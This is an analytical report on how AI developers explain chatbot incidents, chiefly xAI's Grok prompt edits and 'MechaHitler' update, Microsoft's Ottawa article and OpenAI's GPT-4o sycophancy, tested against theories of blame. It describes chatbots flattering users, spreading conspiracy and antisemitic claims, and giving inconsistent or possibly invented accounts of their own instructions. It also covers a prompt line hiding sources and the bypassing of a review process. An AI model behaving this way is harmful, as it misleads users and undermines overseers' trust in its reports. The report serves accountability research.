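# How AI developers assign blame when their chatbots misbehave

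## How a technical cause differs from responsibility

An incident statement is a public account, by an AI developer or someone speaking for it, of why one of its systems misbehaved. Microsoft published an early one in 2016, attributing the racist posts of its Twitter chatbot Tay to a coordinated attack by users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has attributed outbursts by its chatbot Grok to an employee's unauthorized edit and, another time, to a code update. When Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, Google attributed the errors to the way it had tuned the system. When a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began flattering users, OpenAI attributed the change to its training signals.

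Each company named a cause that may well be real, but the cause doesn't establish who made the decisions that allowed it to do damage. Responsibility shifting means explaining an incident so that responsibility falls on someone or something other than the people who made those decisions, and a true explanation can do this as well as a false one. The number of decisions that go into a chatbot's answer helps explain how.

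### How a chatbot's behavior is produced

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing chosen by researchers. The base model can imitate almost any voice in that collection, pleasant or vile, so the developer trains it further to give it a manner and some limits. This second stage is called post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer statement on the GPT-4o episode, describes it in some detail. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

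The scores are reward signals, which OpenAI says are meant to measure several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 1.4 to 1.1. If accuracy counts three times as much, A wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Researchers have to choose the weights because the mathematics does not determine them, and their managers decide what the researchers are aiming for.

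Many developers also write down how their model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Policy staff and executives decide what goes into such a document. Training and testing teams then have to turn it into scores and checks, and they may do this badly or only in part.

After training, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. Staff can change it without retraining the model, so an edit can quickly fix the model's behavior or break it. OpenAI first tried to fix the flattery by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous model took roughly another day. Ordinary software around the model fetches search results, stores memories about the user or filters answers. Engineers decide what this code passes to the model and who may change it.

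The next stage is testing, which OpenAI said included fixed test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and trials on a small share of users. Managers choose what to test for and which results can stop a release. In early 2025, the OpenAI evaluations that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and made-up facts were used more to track progress. Deciding which results can stop a release is a leadership choice, meaning a decision by those in charge about aims, staffing, testing, release or acceptable risk. Releasing the model is another. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model" and named no individual.

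The chain is even longer when a company builds on other people's work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows machine-learning systems in general from the first framing of a task to monitoring after release. It lists designers, engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists among the people involved, plus an indefinite number of outsiders if the company reuses models or toolkits. A bias can enter with the choice of data and grow when someone later picks the "best" model. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, wrote in 1996 that the most visible immediate cause of a mishap often lies somewhere other than where people made the decisions.

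### Three questions that statements tend to merge

In an incident statement, a developer often explains only what set off the chatbot's behavior, leaving readers to assume that this also explains which earlier decisions allowed the behavior and who should answer for it.

The first question is what the proximate cause was, meaning the last event that set the behavior off. In the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, it was a rubber seal that failed in the cold, as the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how little a proximate cause can explain. Some engineers knew about the seal and warned against launching. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch, and that pressure would have remained even if the seal had been replaced.

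In an invented example, users complain that a company's cooking assistant lectures them. The head of product asks for something friendlier by Friday, so an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to contradict users about their own food. The next day, the assistant tells several people that home-canned beans from jars with bulging lids are fine to eat. The answers stop when engineers delete the line and return when they restore it on a test server.

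The faulty instruction caused the answers, and the evidence for this is about as good as such evidence gets. But this doesn't establish who was responsible. The head of product had asked for fewer objections without making an exception for safety. The engineering director let one person edit the live prompt without anyone else reviewing the changes. The head of testing ran safety tests on new models but never on new instructions. The policy team had written a specification that told the model to respect users' choices but didn't mention food poisoning. The chief executive had turned down a request to hire a reviewer.

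*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) sets out three conditions that most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. The engineer clearly meets the first. Whether she could have foreseen the beans is debatable, and she had a deadline that she did not set. The engineering director was further from the event, but he knew that nobody checked prompt edits and could have changed that at any time. The person closest to a failure can therefore meet the conditions less fully than people several steps removed from it.

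The opposite mistake is to list so many contributors that nobody is held responsible. The encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. But many of those involved could have acted differently, so it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible.

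One solution is to separate causing harm from owing an explanation for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or the press. The actor must explain itself to the forum, which can judge and perhaps punish it. Some people owe that explanation because of their position, even if they did not personally do the damage. On this view, the cooking company's chief executive has to answer for the beans although he never saw the line.

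### What companies do when they explain themselves

Companies gave this kind of explanation long before chatbots existed. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) offers the best-known list of ways a company can respond to an accusation. Benoit argues that a company's image is in danger when an audience believes that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. The company can dispute its responsibility, either by denial or by what Benoit calls evasion. It can also make the act look less bad, for instance by stressing its good record or compensating victims. Finally, it can promise to correct the problem, or apologize.

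The table covers the strategies that matter most for AI incidents. The first two columns follow Benoit. The third, which is not from Benoit, applies his categories to AI developers.

| Strategy | Benoit's illustration | AI explanation of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the blame | Exxon blamed Alaskan officials and the Coast Guard for delays in cleaning up the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | An employee changed the system prompt without permission |
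| Provocation | A firm moves its plant because a new state law cut its profits | Users goaded or tricked the model |
| Lack of information or control ("defeasibility") | An executive misses a meeting because nobody told him of the new time | The tests looked good, and nobody can fully predict a model's output |
| Accident | Sears called its mistaken car repairs inadvertent | A code update had an unintended side effect |
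| Good intentions | Sears said it would never intentionally betray its customers' trust | The developer was trying to make the model fairer or friendlier |
| Corrective action | AT&T promised to examine all its facilities after a telephone outage | The developer has withdrawn the update and will add tests |
| Apology ("mortification") | AT&T's chairman apologized to everyone affected | The developer is sorry for what the model wrote |

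The idea of provocation is awkward to apply to AI. Ordinarily, the person who is provoked also decides how to respond. When users provoke a chatbot, the developer has already decided, through training and testing, how it will respond.

Nissenbaum's 1996 essay included "bugs" among the barriers to accountability in computing, because programmers could present errors as natural hazards that were nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a well-trained statistical model makes some mistakes. That seems right, but the excuse covers only the mistakes, not people's decisions about what error rate to accept and where to deploy the system.

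Any of these labels can apply to a true explanation or a false one. Benoit studies persuasion, and he considers what the audience believes more important to a company's image than what happened. The makers of Tylenol blamed an unknown poisoner for the deaths of people who took their capsules, and they were correct. They also introduced tamper-resistant packaging while denying responsibility, so a company can offer a remedy without admitting fault. Exxon had less success blaming the captain of the *Valdez*. It had hired him and given him the ship, and Benoit concludes that even if the captain was at fault, the company should at best share responsibility with him. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer that blames an employee.

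Benoit advises companies at fault to admit it immediately, but he concedes that an apology can invite lawsuits. A company may therefore leave information out of an incident statement because of legal advice as much as any wish to deceive, though the omission leaves readers uninformed in either case.

### Scapegoats and crumple zones

Writers use "scapegoating", the obvious name for misplaced blame, in two senses. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) uses it to mean displacing blame onto a less powerful target in a way that protects more powerful actors. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, defines it more strictly as unmerited blame that somebody knowingly misplaces. Showing scapegoating in the strict sense requires evidence of what a company's leaders knew, which outsiders seldom have. Showing that a company shifted responsibility doesn't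 require that evidence, and the blame may be merited. The engineer who added the line about food did cause the bad answers. If her employer talks only about her, it has shifted responsibility without necessarily scapegoating her in the strict sense.

People can also wrongly blame the machine. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but intends nothing. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 framework based partly on interviews with AI practitioners, adds that a system that imitates people encourages users to credit it with agency, which shifts accountability to something that cannot bear it. It quotes one researcher's complaint that talk of conscious machines "detracts from the real-life harm".

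In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, identified a related pattern in which blame moves the other way, from the system to a person. She defines a moral crumple zone as a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

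Her first case is the 1979 partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators shut off emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse, and newspapers soon named human error as the main cause. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators acted on misleading readings. Management had also let a recurring pipe problem continue for weeks and told workers to cut corners on valve tests. A second case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although investigators found that the software had misidentified the victim and that the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car, was off while Uber's software drove.

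Elish insists that "moral crumple zone" is more than another word for a scapegoat, because no one has to plan it. The system's design leaves a human as the only part that can officially fail. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 case, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had come before the publicity. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident, which is also when AI developers issue their first statements.

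The concept needs some care when applied to chatbots. An employee who rewrites a system prompt has a great deal of control over the text she changes, so the concept fits her poorly if that is all we consider. It fits better to the extent that she had no say over the deadline, the review process or the tests. It applies more straightforwardly to a user who relies on a chatbot's answer and is then told he should have checked it.

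### Blame as diagnostic information

Killoran and Park, two business-school researchers, argue that public blame of an AI system carries information about where the system and its institutions failed. They accept that responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends, and that AI systems have none of these, but they don't think people who blame one are simply confused. In their view, critics who dismiss the blame as scapegoating throw this information away.

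They sort the complaints into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" expresses ignorance and suggests a failure of transparency. "I couldn't change what it decided" expresses diminished control and suggests that the designers or the deploying institution took authority away from people who should have kept it. "It should never allow that to happen" expresses condemnation and points to a breach of shared norms somewhere in design, training or deployment. Complaints about the bulging jars would mostly be of the third kind, so an investigator would examine the specification and the safety tests as well as the edited line.

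This is a sensible use of complaints, but the article is an opinion piece. Its categories draw on earlier empirical work, but it includes no test of whether sorting blame this way leads investigators to the right decisions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. Participants in its experiments kept holding developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main cause, which is encouraging. Yet they judged a developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or had never run any. Those are quite different leadership choices, and an investigator couldn't tell from such judgments which one had occurred.

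Other findings give less support to the idea that people who blame a machine also blame its makers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, summarizes an earlier experiment with stories based on real AI failures. Participants who read about a moral violation judged the AI more harshly but were no harsher on its programmers, its users or the organization responsible for it. Public blame seems most useful for learning what people expected of a system. It is weaker evidence about who let them down, and if a company has already said "the algorithm did it", people who blame the AI may be repeating the company's explanation.

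### Five questions for testing a statement

An AI developer could investigate a failure without looking for someone to blame and still assign accountability for the decisions behind it. Engineers often write blameless postmortems, which examine the conditions behind a failure without punishing individuals. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations with strong safety records that investigate failures this way while still assigning accountability for decisions clearly.

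The five questions below are original to this report, though they draw on the works above. The first three concern candor, meaning how fully a company discloses the cause, the decisions behind it and the evidence needed to check it. The last two concern consistency, meaning how well the statement agrees with what the company later says and does and with later evidence.

1. Is the cause specific enough to check? The cooking company could publish the line, the time of the edit and the result of restoring it. "An internal error" gives outsiders nothing that could turn out to be false.

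2. Does the company name the decisions behind the cause? Job roles are enough. Readers need to learn who could change the system, who approved the release and which tests the company skipped or overruled.

3. Does the company say whether its written rules were right? A model can break a good rule or follow a bad one. If the cooking assistant's specification told it to defer to users, deleting one line of the prompt leaves the same instruction in force elsewhere.

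4. Does the remedy match the stated cause? A company that blames one employee and then retrains its model probably had a wider problem than it described. A broad remedy can also be plain caution, as with Tylenol's packaging, so a mismatch is a reason to ask further and does not prove that the statement was false.

5. Does later evidence agree? Court records, independent tests and the company's own later explanations all count here. So does a second incident of the same kind, particularly if it comes after the company has announced that it fixed the first.

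## Blaming an employee who acted without permission

Twice in the first half of 2025, xAI blamed political behavior by Grok on someone editing its system prompt without approval. The edits were probably the immediate cause both times, but outsiders know much less about who wanted them and why xAI's controls didn't stop them.

### The February 2025 instruction

xAI released Grok 3, its newest model at the time, in mid-February 2025. Musk advertised it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI" with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and users soon got it to name Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, his own social network. That weekend, they discovered a new line in its instructions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes it: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." The line had surfaced in the reasoning that Grok can display alongside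 an answer. It didn't work very well, since the same answer still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who ran its engineering, confirmed the instruction on Sunday 23 February. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he wrote that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He also said that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, Babuschkin said the employee added the line because they had seen negative posts on X.

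This was a fairly candid incident statement. Babuschkin confirmed the wording, offered a motive and left the employee unnamed, writing that "people make mistakes". He was less clear about how the edit had reached the public. VentureBeat quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, who asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Babuschkin wrote that the employee had asked nobody, but also that code reviewers had missed the change. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the change then went out with a larger update. Both of Babuschkin's claims can be true if the employee didn't consult a manager but still sent the edit through ordinary review. In that case, at least one other person had a chance to stop it, and a newcomer's poor grasp of the culture is only part of the explanation.

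The remark about OpenAI explains even less. xAI had hired this person and given them the ability to change a live product. The edit shielded xAI's owner, Musk, from criticism, and it would be odd for an employee to have learned to do that at OpenAI, whose executives he had been feuding with for years. xAI had set a more obvious example days earlier, when users got Grok to name Trump and Musk as deserving the death penalty and the company stopped those answers by adding a line to the prompt. That change was much easier to defend than hiding sources from users, but a new employee could still have concluded from it that xAI dealt with embarrassing answers by editing the prompt.

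Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI kept its prompts open and users had caught the problem. Users did catch it, and xAI acted quickly. But the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. And users can only catch a bad instruction after xAI has released it.

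Removing the line didn't bring the old answers back for good. By 13 April, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 treated the question of who spreads the most misinformation on X as inconclusive, even when it was rephrased. The outlet's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI maintained the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI adjusted the model another way, such as through further training. That's plausible, but a handful of test questions can't distinguish a deliberate adjustment from a side effect of an unrelated change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when asked for more openness about such controls.

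### The May 2025 statement, claim by claim

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries, HBO's name changes and a picture from a dog show. The phrase refers to the claim that the country's white farmers are being killed in a racially motivated campaign. The evidence doesn't support the claim, but Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted it for years. Many of Grok's replies called it controversial without quite endorsing it. Within hours the replies stopped, and many were deleted.

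xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, before posting a statement late on Thursday. (It was already 16 May in Universal Time, the date on Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and some accounts therefore place the statement on the Friday.) VentureBeat reproduces the full text, which is short.

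xAI's account of the cause was that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". This part is credible. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had tested Grok herself and told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answer. Chatbot output normally varies, and Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also suspected the prompt, since editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot if nobody cares what else the edit affects. There are more careful methods. Anthropic once made a version of its model Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the parts of the network that represented the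 bridge and amplifying them, which takes far more work than typing a sentence.

xAI also said in the statement that the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". It didn't quote the policies, so readers can't tell whether they forbid steering Grok's politics or only forbid doing so without approval. The difference matters because xAI does shape Grok's politics through approved channels. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* mentions internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which xAI advised the workers who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". In the official prompt it published that Thursday, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". These instructions make it harder to tell which core value the edit violated, though neither is an order to talk about South Africa.

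xAI then said, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." In a typical review process, an engineer proposes a change, a colleague reads and approves it, and software then puts it into the live product. The software may block unapproved changes, or the company may trust engineers to seek approval. Many companies also let a few senior people bypass review in an emergency, when something breaks and nobody is available to approve the fix. "Circumvented" could mean that someone used an emergency bypass, edited the live prompt directly or approved their own change. We would draw quite different conclusions about xAI if a junior engineer had found a gap in the process than if a senior one had used a privilege.

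Publishing the prompts is the remedy most useful to outsiders. xAI put them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised that the public could comment on every change. Anyone can look there for a line like February's. But the prompts don't show changes made through training or filters, and readers have to rely on xAI to post the text that Grok really receives. In July, xAI blamed another outburst partly on a prompt line that the programmer Simon Willison noticed was missing from the published history.

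xAI also promised "additional checks and measures" so that employees could no longer edit the prompt without review. Preventing that was presumably the purpose of the existing process, and xAI didn't specify what it would add. The last promise was a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. This fits a change made at 3:15 in the morning, though monitoring shortens an incident and doesn't prevent one.

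So the remedies broadly match the stated cause. That counts in xAI's favor, even if most of them are too vague to check.

### What xAI withheld

The statement left out most of what a reader would need in order to assign responsibility:

- *The person.* xAI gave neither a name nor a job title. It didn't even state outright that an employee had made the change, although its promise to restrict "xAI employees" implies it. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but it came from a Grok reply to xAI's post.
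- *The motive.* A political stunt, a disgruntled worker and a botched experiment would all fit what xAI disclosed.
- *The exact text of the change.* xAI described it only as directing a response on a political topic.
- *How the person got around the review.* Without this, nobody outside can judge whether the promised checks would have stopped it.
- *Any consequence.* CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or fired the employee and got no answer by the time it published.

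On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and accounts differ on whether xAI blamed the same unauthorized change for this. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that it did, whereas The Decoder reports that xAI never clarified whether the two were connected.

xAI's decision not to name the employee is defensible, since naming them could have exposed them to harassment, and a good blameless postmortem wouldn't name them either. But a postmortem would include the text of the edit and explain how it got into the prompt. xAI had confirmed the exact wording in February and was already publishing the rest of the prompt, so privacy is a poor reason for withholding this passage.

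### Grok's explanations of its own instructions

With no official text of the altered prompt available, many people asked Grok for it. Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist and *New York Times* columnist, what it presented as that prompt. The text included an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to bring it up even when a question was about something else, which would neatly explain the behavior.

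It's still weak evidence. A model receives its system prompt as text, so it can sometimes repeat it accurately, but it can also invent a plausible prompt that suits the conversation. Grok's replies were also inconsistent. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that when CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it denied it. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed a rogue employee, but it also suggested to CNN that recent discussions on X or its training data might have influenced it. By then it could have been rewording xAI's own post. The evidence for the February line is stronger because Babuschkin confirmed it.

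Grok also dismissed the theory that the rogue employee was Musk, writing that the boss wouldn't need to act in secret. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Grok's reply is no evidence of what happened inside xAI, because Grok has no access to that information.

### What "unauthorized" takes for granted

When xAI calls an edit unauthorized, it is saying that its policies were right and that the person who broke them is at fault. That may be accurate, but xAI is also admitting that one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else agreeing to it.

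xAI has not identified who decided which employees could edit the live prompt and whether software would enforce the review. The decision presumably belonged to its engineering leadership, which in February meant Babuschkin, and above him to Musk. Like the engineering director in the cooking example, that person could have required a second approval at any time.

By May, xAI's leaders also had reason to foresee the problem. Foreseeability is often the hardest of the usual conditions for moral responsibility to establish from outside, but the February incident is strong evidence of it here. A former engineer had publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review, and xAI then had about eleven weeks to make sure they couldn't. The two failures may have differed, since better reviewers would have caught the February line but wouldn't have stopped somebody who avoided review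 altogether. In its May statement, xAI didn't mention February or explain what it had fixed since then.

By xAI's account, the February employee is closer to being in a moral crumple zone than whoever made the May edit. Reviewers had let the February change through, but only the new employee took the blame. Whoever made the May edit apparently evaded review on purpose.

### The suspicions about Musk

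Many people suspected that the unauthorized person was Musk or someone acting for him. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* makes the fullest case for this. The day before the incident, Musk shared a video of white crosses in South Africa. The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about the video, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Someone made the unauthorized edit the next morning.

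Gizmodo also cites a 2023 Platformer report that Musk was furious that a Super Bowl tweet by President Biden had far outperformed his own. According to that report, he demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm, and his posts then flooded users' feeds. During the May incident, Musk shared a documentary promoted by a South African white nationalist group, according to Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025).

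This gives Musk a motive and a record of interfering with his products, but it doesn't connect him to the prompt edit, and Gizmodo acknowledges that it has no proof. The time of the edit doesn't show who made it either. Musk was traveling to Qatar, where it was early afternoon, so he may well have been awake, but so were plenty of engineers in other time zones and perhaps a few in California. Babuschkin explicitly denied Musk's involvement in February. xAI's May statement contained no such denial, but leaving it out doesn't amount to admitting that he was involved.

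However, an owner who wanted Grok to take his view of South Africa could have ordered the change openly and had it tested. The crude edit in the middle of the night brought ridicule on his product. That makes his direct involvement less likely, but still possible, since owners sometimes ignore their own procedures and the Super Bowl episode wasn't subtle either.

Gizmodo also raises a third possibility, that somebody at xAI saw Grok correcting Musk and tried to help him without being asked. This seems at least as plausible as the others, because it resembles what Babuschkin said had happened in February, when an employee saw bad publicity and thought an edit would help. The edit would then be unauthorized, as xAI claimed, but Musk would still bear some responsibility for running a company where employees expected such favors to be welcome. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

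xAI could probably settle the matter, since companies normally log who changes a live system. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, calls for audit trails and for disclosure whenever a company adjusts a model because of an executive's decision or the news cycle. She also contrasts Musk's silence with Google's response to Gemini's historical pictures, when the executive in charge published an explanation and an apology. Musk had mocked Google at the time for imposing its politics on a model. When she wrote, he hadn't directly acknowledged what Grok was doing.

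### Microsoft's "human error" in Ottawa

xAI blamed a person for changing a machine. Microsoft's explanation of a travel article in August 2023 blamed a person for failing to catch what a machine had produced.

The article, a list of things to do in Ottawa, appeared on Microsoft's MSN site under the byline "Microsoft Travel". It recommended the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity that feeds people who can't afford groceries, and advised tourists: "Life is already difficult enough. Consider going into it on an empty stomach." CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* quotes Rachael Wilson of the food bank, who called the line "incredibly insensitive" and assumed an AI had written it. Her colleague Samantha Koziara thought no human editor had seen it.

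Microsoft first said it had removed the article and was investigating "how it made it through our review process", according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI listed Ottawa Food Bank in travel guide*. It then told MobileSyrup and other outlets that the problem was "human error", that no "unsupervised AI" had published the article, and that the content came from "algorithmic techniques with human review, not a large language model or AI system".

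This may be literally true. A program can assemble a travel list without a language model, for example by collecting the names people often search for in a city and adding text from elsewhere. Such a program couldn't distinguish a food bank from a tourist attraction. A human reviewer is supposed to catch that error, and any reviewer who approved the article made a mistake.

But a reviewer's mistake explains only why the article was published, not why the software put a food bank on the list. Microsoft never disclosed who or what had written the sentence about the empty stomach. It also didn't define "AI system", so whether its denial is accurate depends on what the term covers. Endicott's *Microsoft blames human error, not AI* interprets the wording as suggesting that AI had been involved under supervision.

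Microsoft also did not describe the reviewer's working conditions. It had laid off journalists in 2020 as it automated its news service. Engadget's *Microsoft retracts AI-written article advising tourists to visit a food bank* notes that Microsoft promised "human oversight" of algorithms that sorted through hundreds of thousands of items. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reviewer had half an hour for the Ottawa list and was careless, or had thirty seconds and was in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a workload that managers had set.

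Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* calls the human a "fall guy" for the machine, while conceding that outsiders can't know what happened. It argues that whether human error was to blame doesn't really matter, because AI companies will exploit such explanations regardless. That goes too far, because the remedy depends on the cause: a careless reviewer needs training or replacing, while an impossible workload calls for more staff or fewer articles. The article is more persuasive about what Microsoft gained, since blaming human error protected the reputation of its technology when it was competing hard to sell AI. Microsoft said only that it was working to keep such content from appearing again, without explaining whether that meant more reviewers or a change to the software.

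## Blaming a code update

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", a version of Hitler from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Less than two months earlier, xAI had blamed an unauthorized edit for Grok's posts about South Africa. This time it blamed a code update, without blaming anyone in particular. Its incident statement was far more detailed than the one in May, and the cause it gave is probably real. But the update can't explain everything Grok wrote that week, and it did damage only because it gave Grok instructions that somebody had written.

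### The days before and after

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics since June, when it told a user that right-wing political violence was more common than left-wing violence. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the users' suggestions included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

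On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was putting "subversive themes" into Hollywood films, and it answered yes, naming Jewish executives. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) reports that Grok gave this reply before xAI added new lines to its published system prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday. The new lines included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated".

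The code update followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. On Tuesday, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok called her Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say" (Maginative, 2025). The name came from a troll account. When users asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok chose Hitler and described rounding people up into camps as effective.

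xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 16 hours after the update. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It launched a new model, Grok 4, on Wednesday. Its apology appeared late on Friday night in California, by then 12 July on the East Coast. CNN's Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, notes that xAI switched the account back on at the same time.

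### How old instructions could produce these posts

xAI (2025) attributed the problem to a change in "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that runs before the model does. When someone tags @grok, such code typically collects the post and the surrounding thread, adds the system prompt and passes everything to the model. xAI's update made the code also add "deprecated" instructions, which are instructions that a team no longer wants to use but may not have deleted.

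Most of the block's eleven instructions look harmless, such as those to reply in the user's language, leave out links and make guesses sound tentative. To find the harmful ones, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether its behavior changed. They singled out three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

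xAI concluded that these lines made Grok "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of an engaging answer. It put particular weight on the line about tone, which led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. (xAI's explanation quotes this line as "follow the tone and context", which isn't quite what the printed instruction says.)

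Suppose a thread opens with several posts sneering at Jewish surnames, and a user asks Grok to explain the pattern. Because Grok is instructed to reflect the tone of the conversation, it writes a sneering reply, which becomes part of the thread. The next time someone tags Grok, its input includes that reply as well as the earlier posts, so there is even more hostility to match. This would help explain why conversations escalated. CBS News observed that Grok several times admitted having misidentified "Steinberg" and then resumed its antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

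### What the update explains

The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the problem seems to have been limited to the public @grok account. In *No Grok No* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that, by all reports at the time, the version people used privately hadn't behaved this way. If both versions ran the same model, the difference must have come from the software and instructions around it.

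Not everyone accepts that they ran the same model. Harwell and Tiku, in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate*, report that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected a "soft launch" of Grok 4 on X. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, describes a clue that supports this suspicion. Early in the outburst, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and users later found that Grok 4 tended to consult Musk's posts before giving opinions. This is only suggestive, since a model instructed to sound human could presumably answer as the wrong person by mistake.

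xAI also deserves credit for printing the whole block of instructions, which it had not done in May. Researchers with access to the model can add those lines to a prompt and see what happens. They would be better placed to check xAI's conclusion if it had also published the ablation results. As it is, nobody outside xAI knows how often the hateful replies returned with the lines in place, or whether one line was enough.

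The order of events is harder to reconcile with a single cause. The Hollywood reply came at least a day before the code update, so the update can't have produced it. The lines published on Sunday evening probably didn't either, unless xAI was using them before it posted them. eWeek notes that as recently as June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. One bad answer to a leading question isn't strong evidence of a change, because a chatbot's answers vary. Still, Grok seems to have changed by the weekend, and the improvement Musk announced on Friday is an obvious possible cause. xAI mentioned neither that announcement nor the "politically incorrect" line in its account of the cause.

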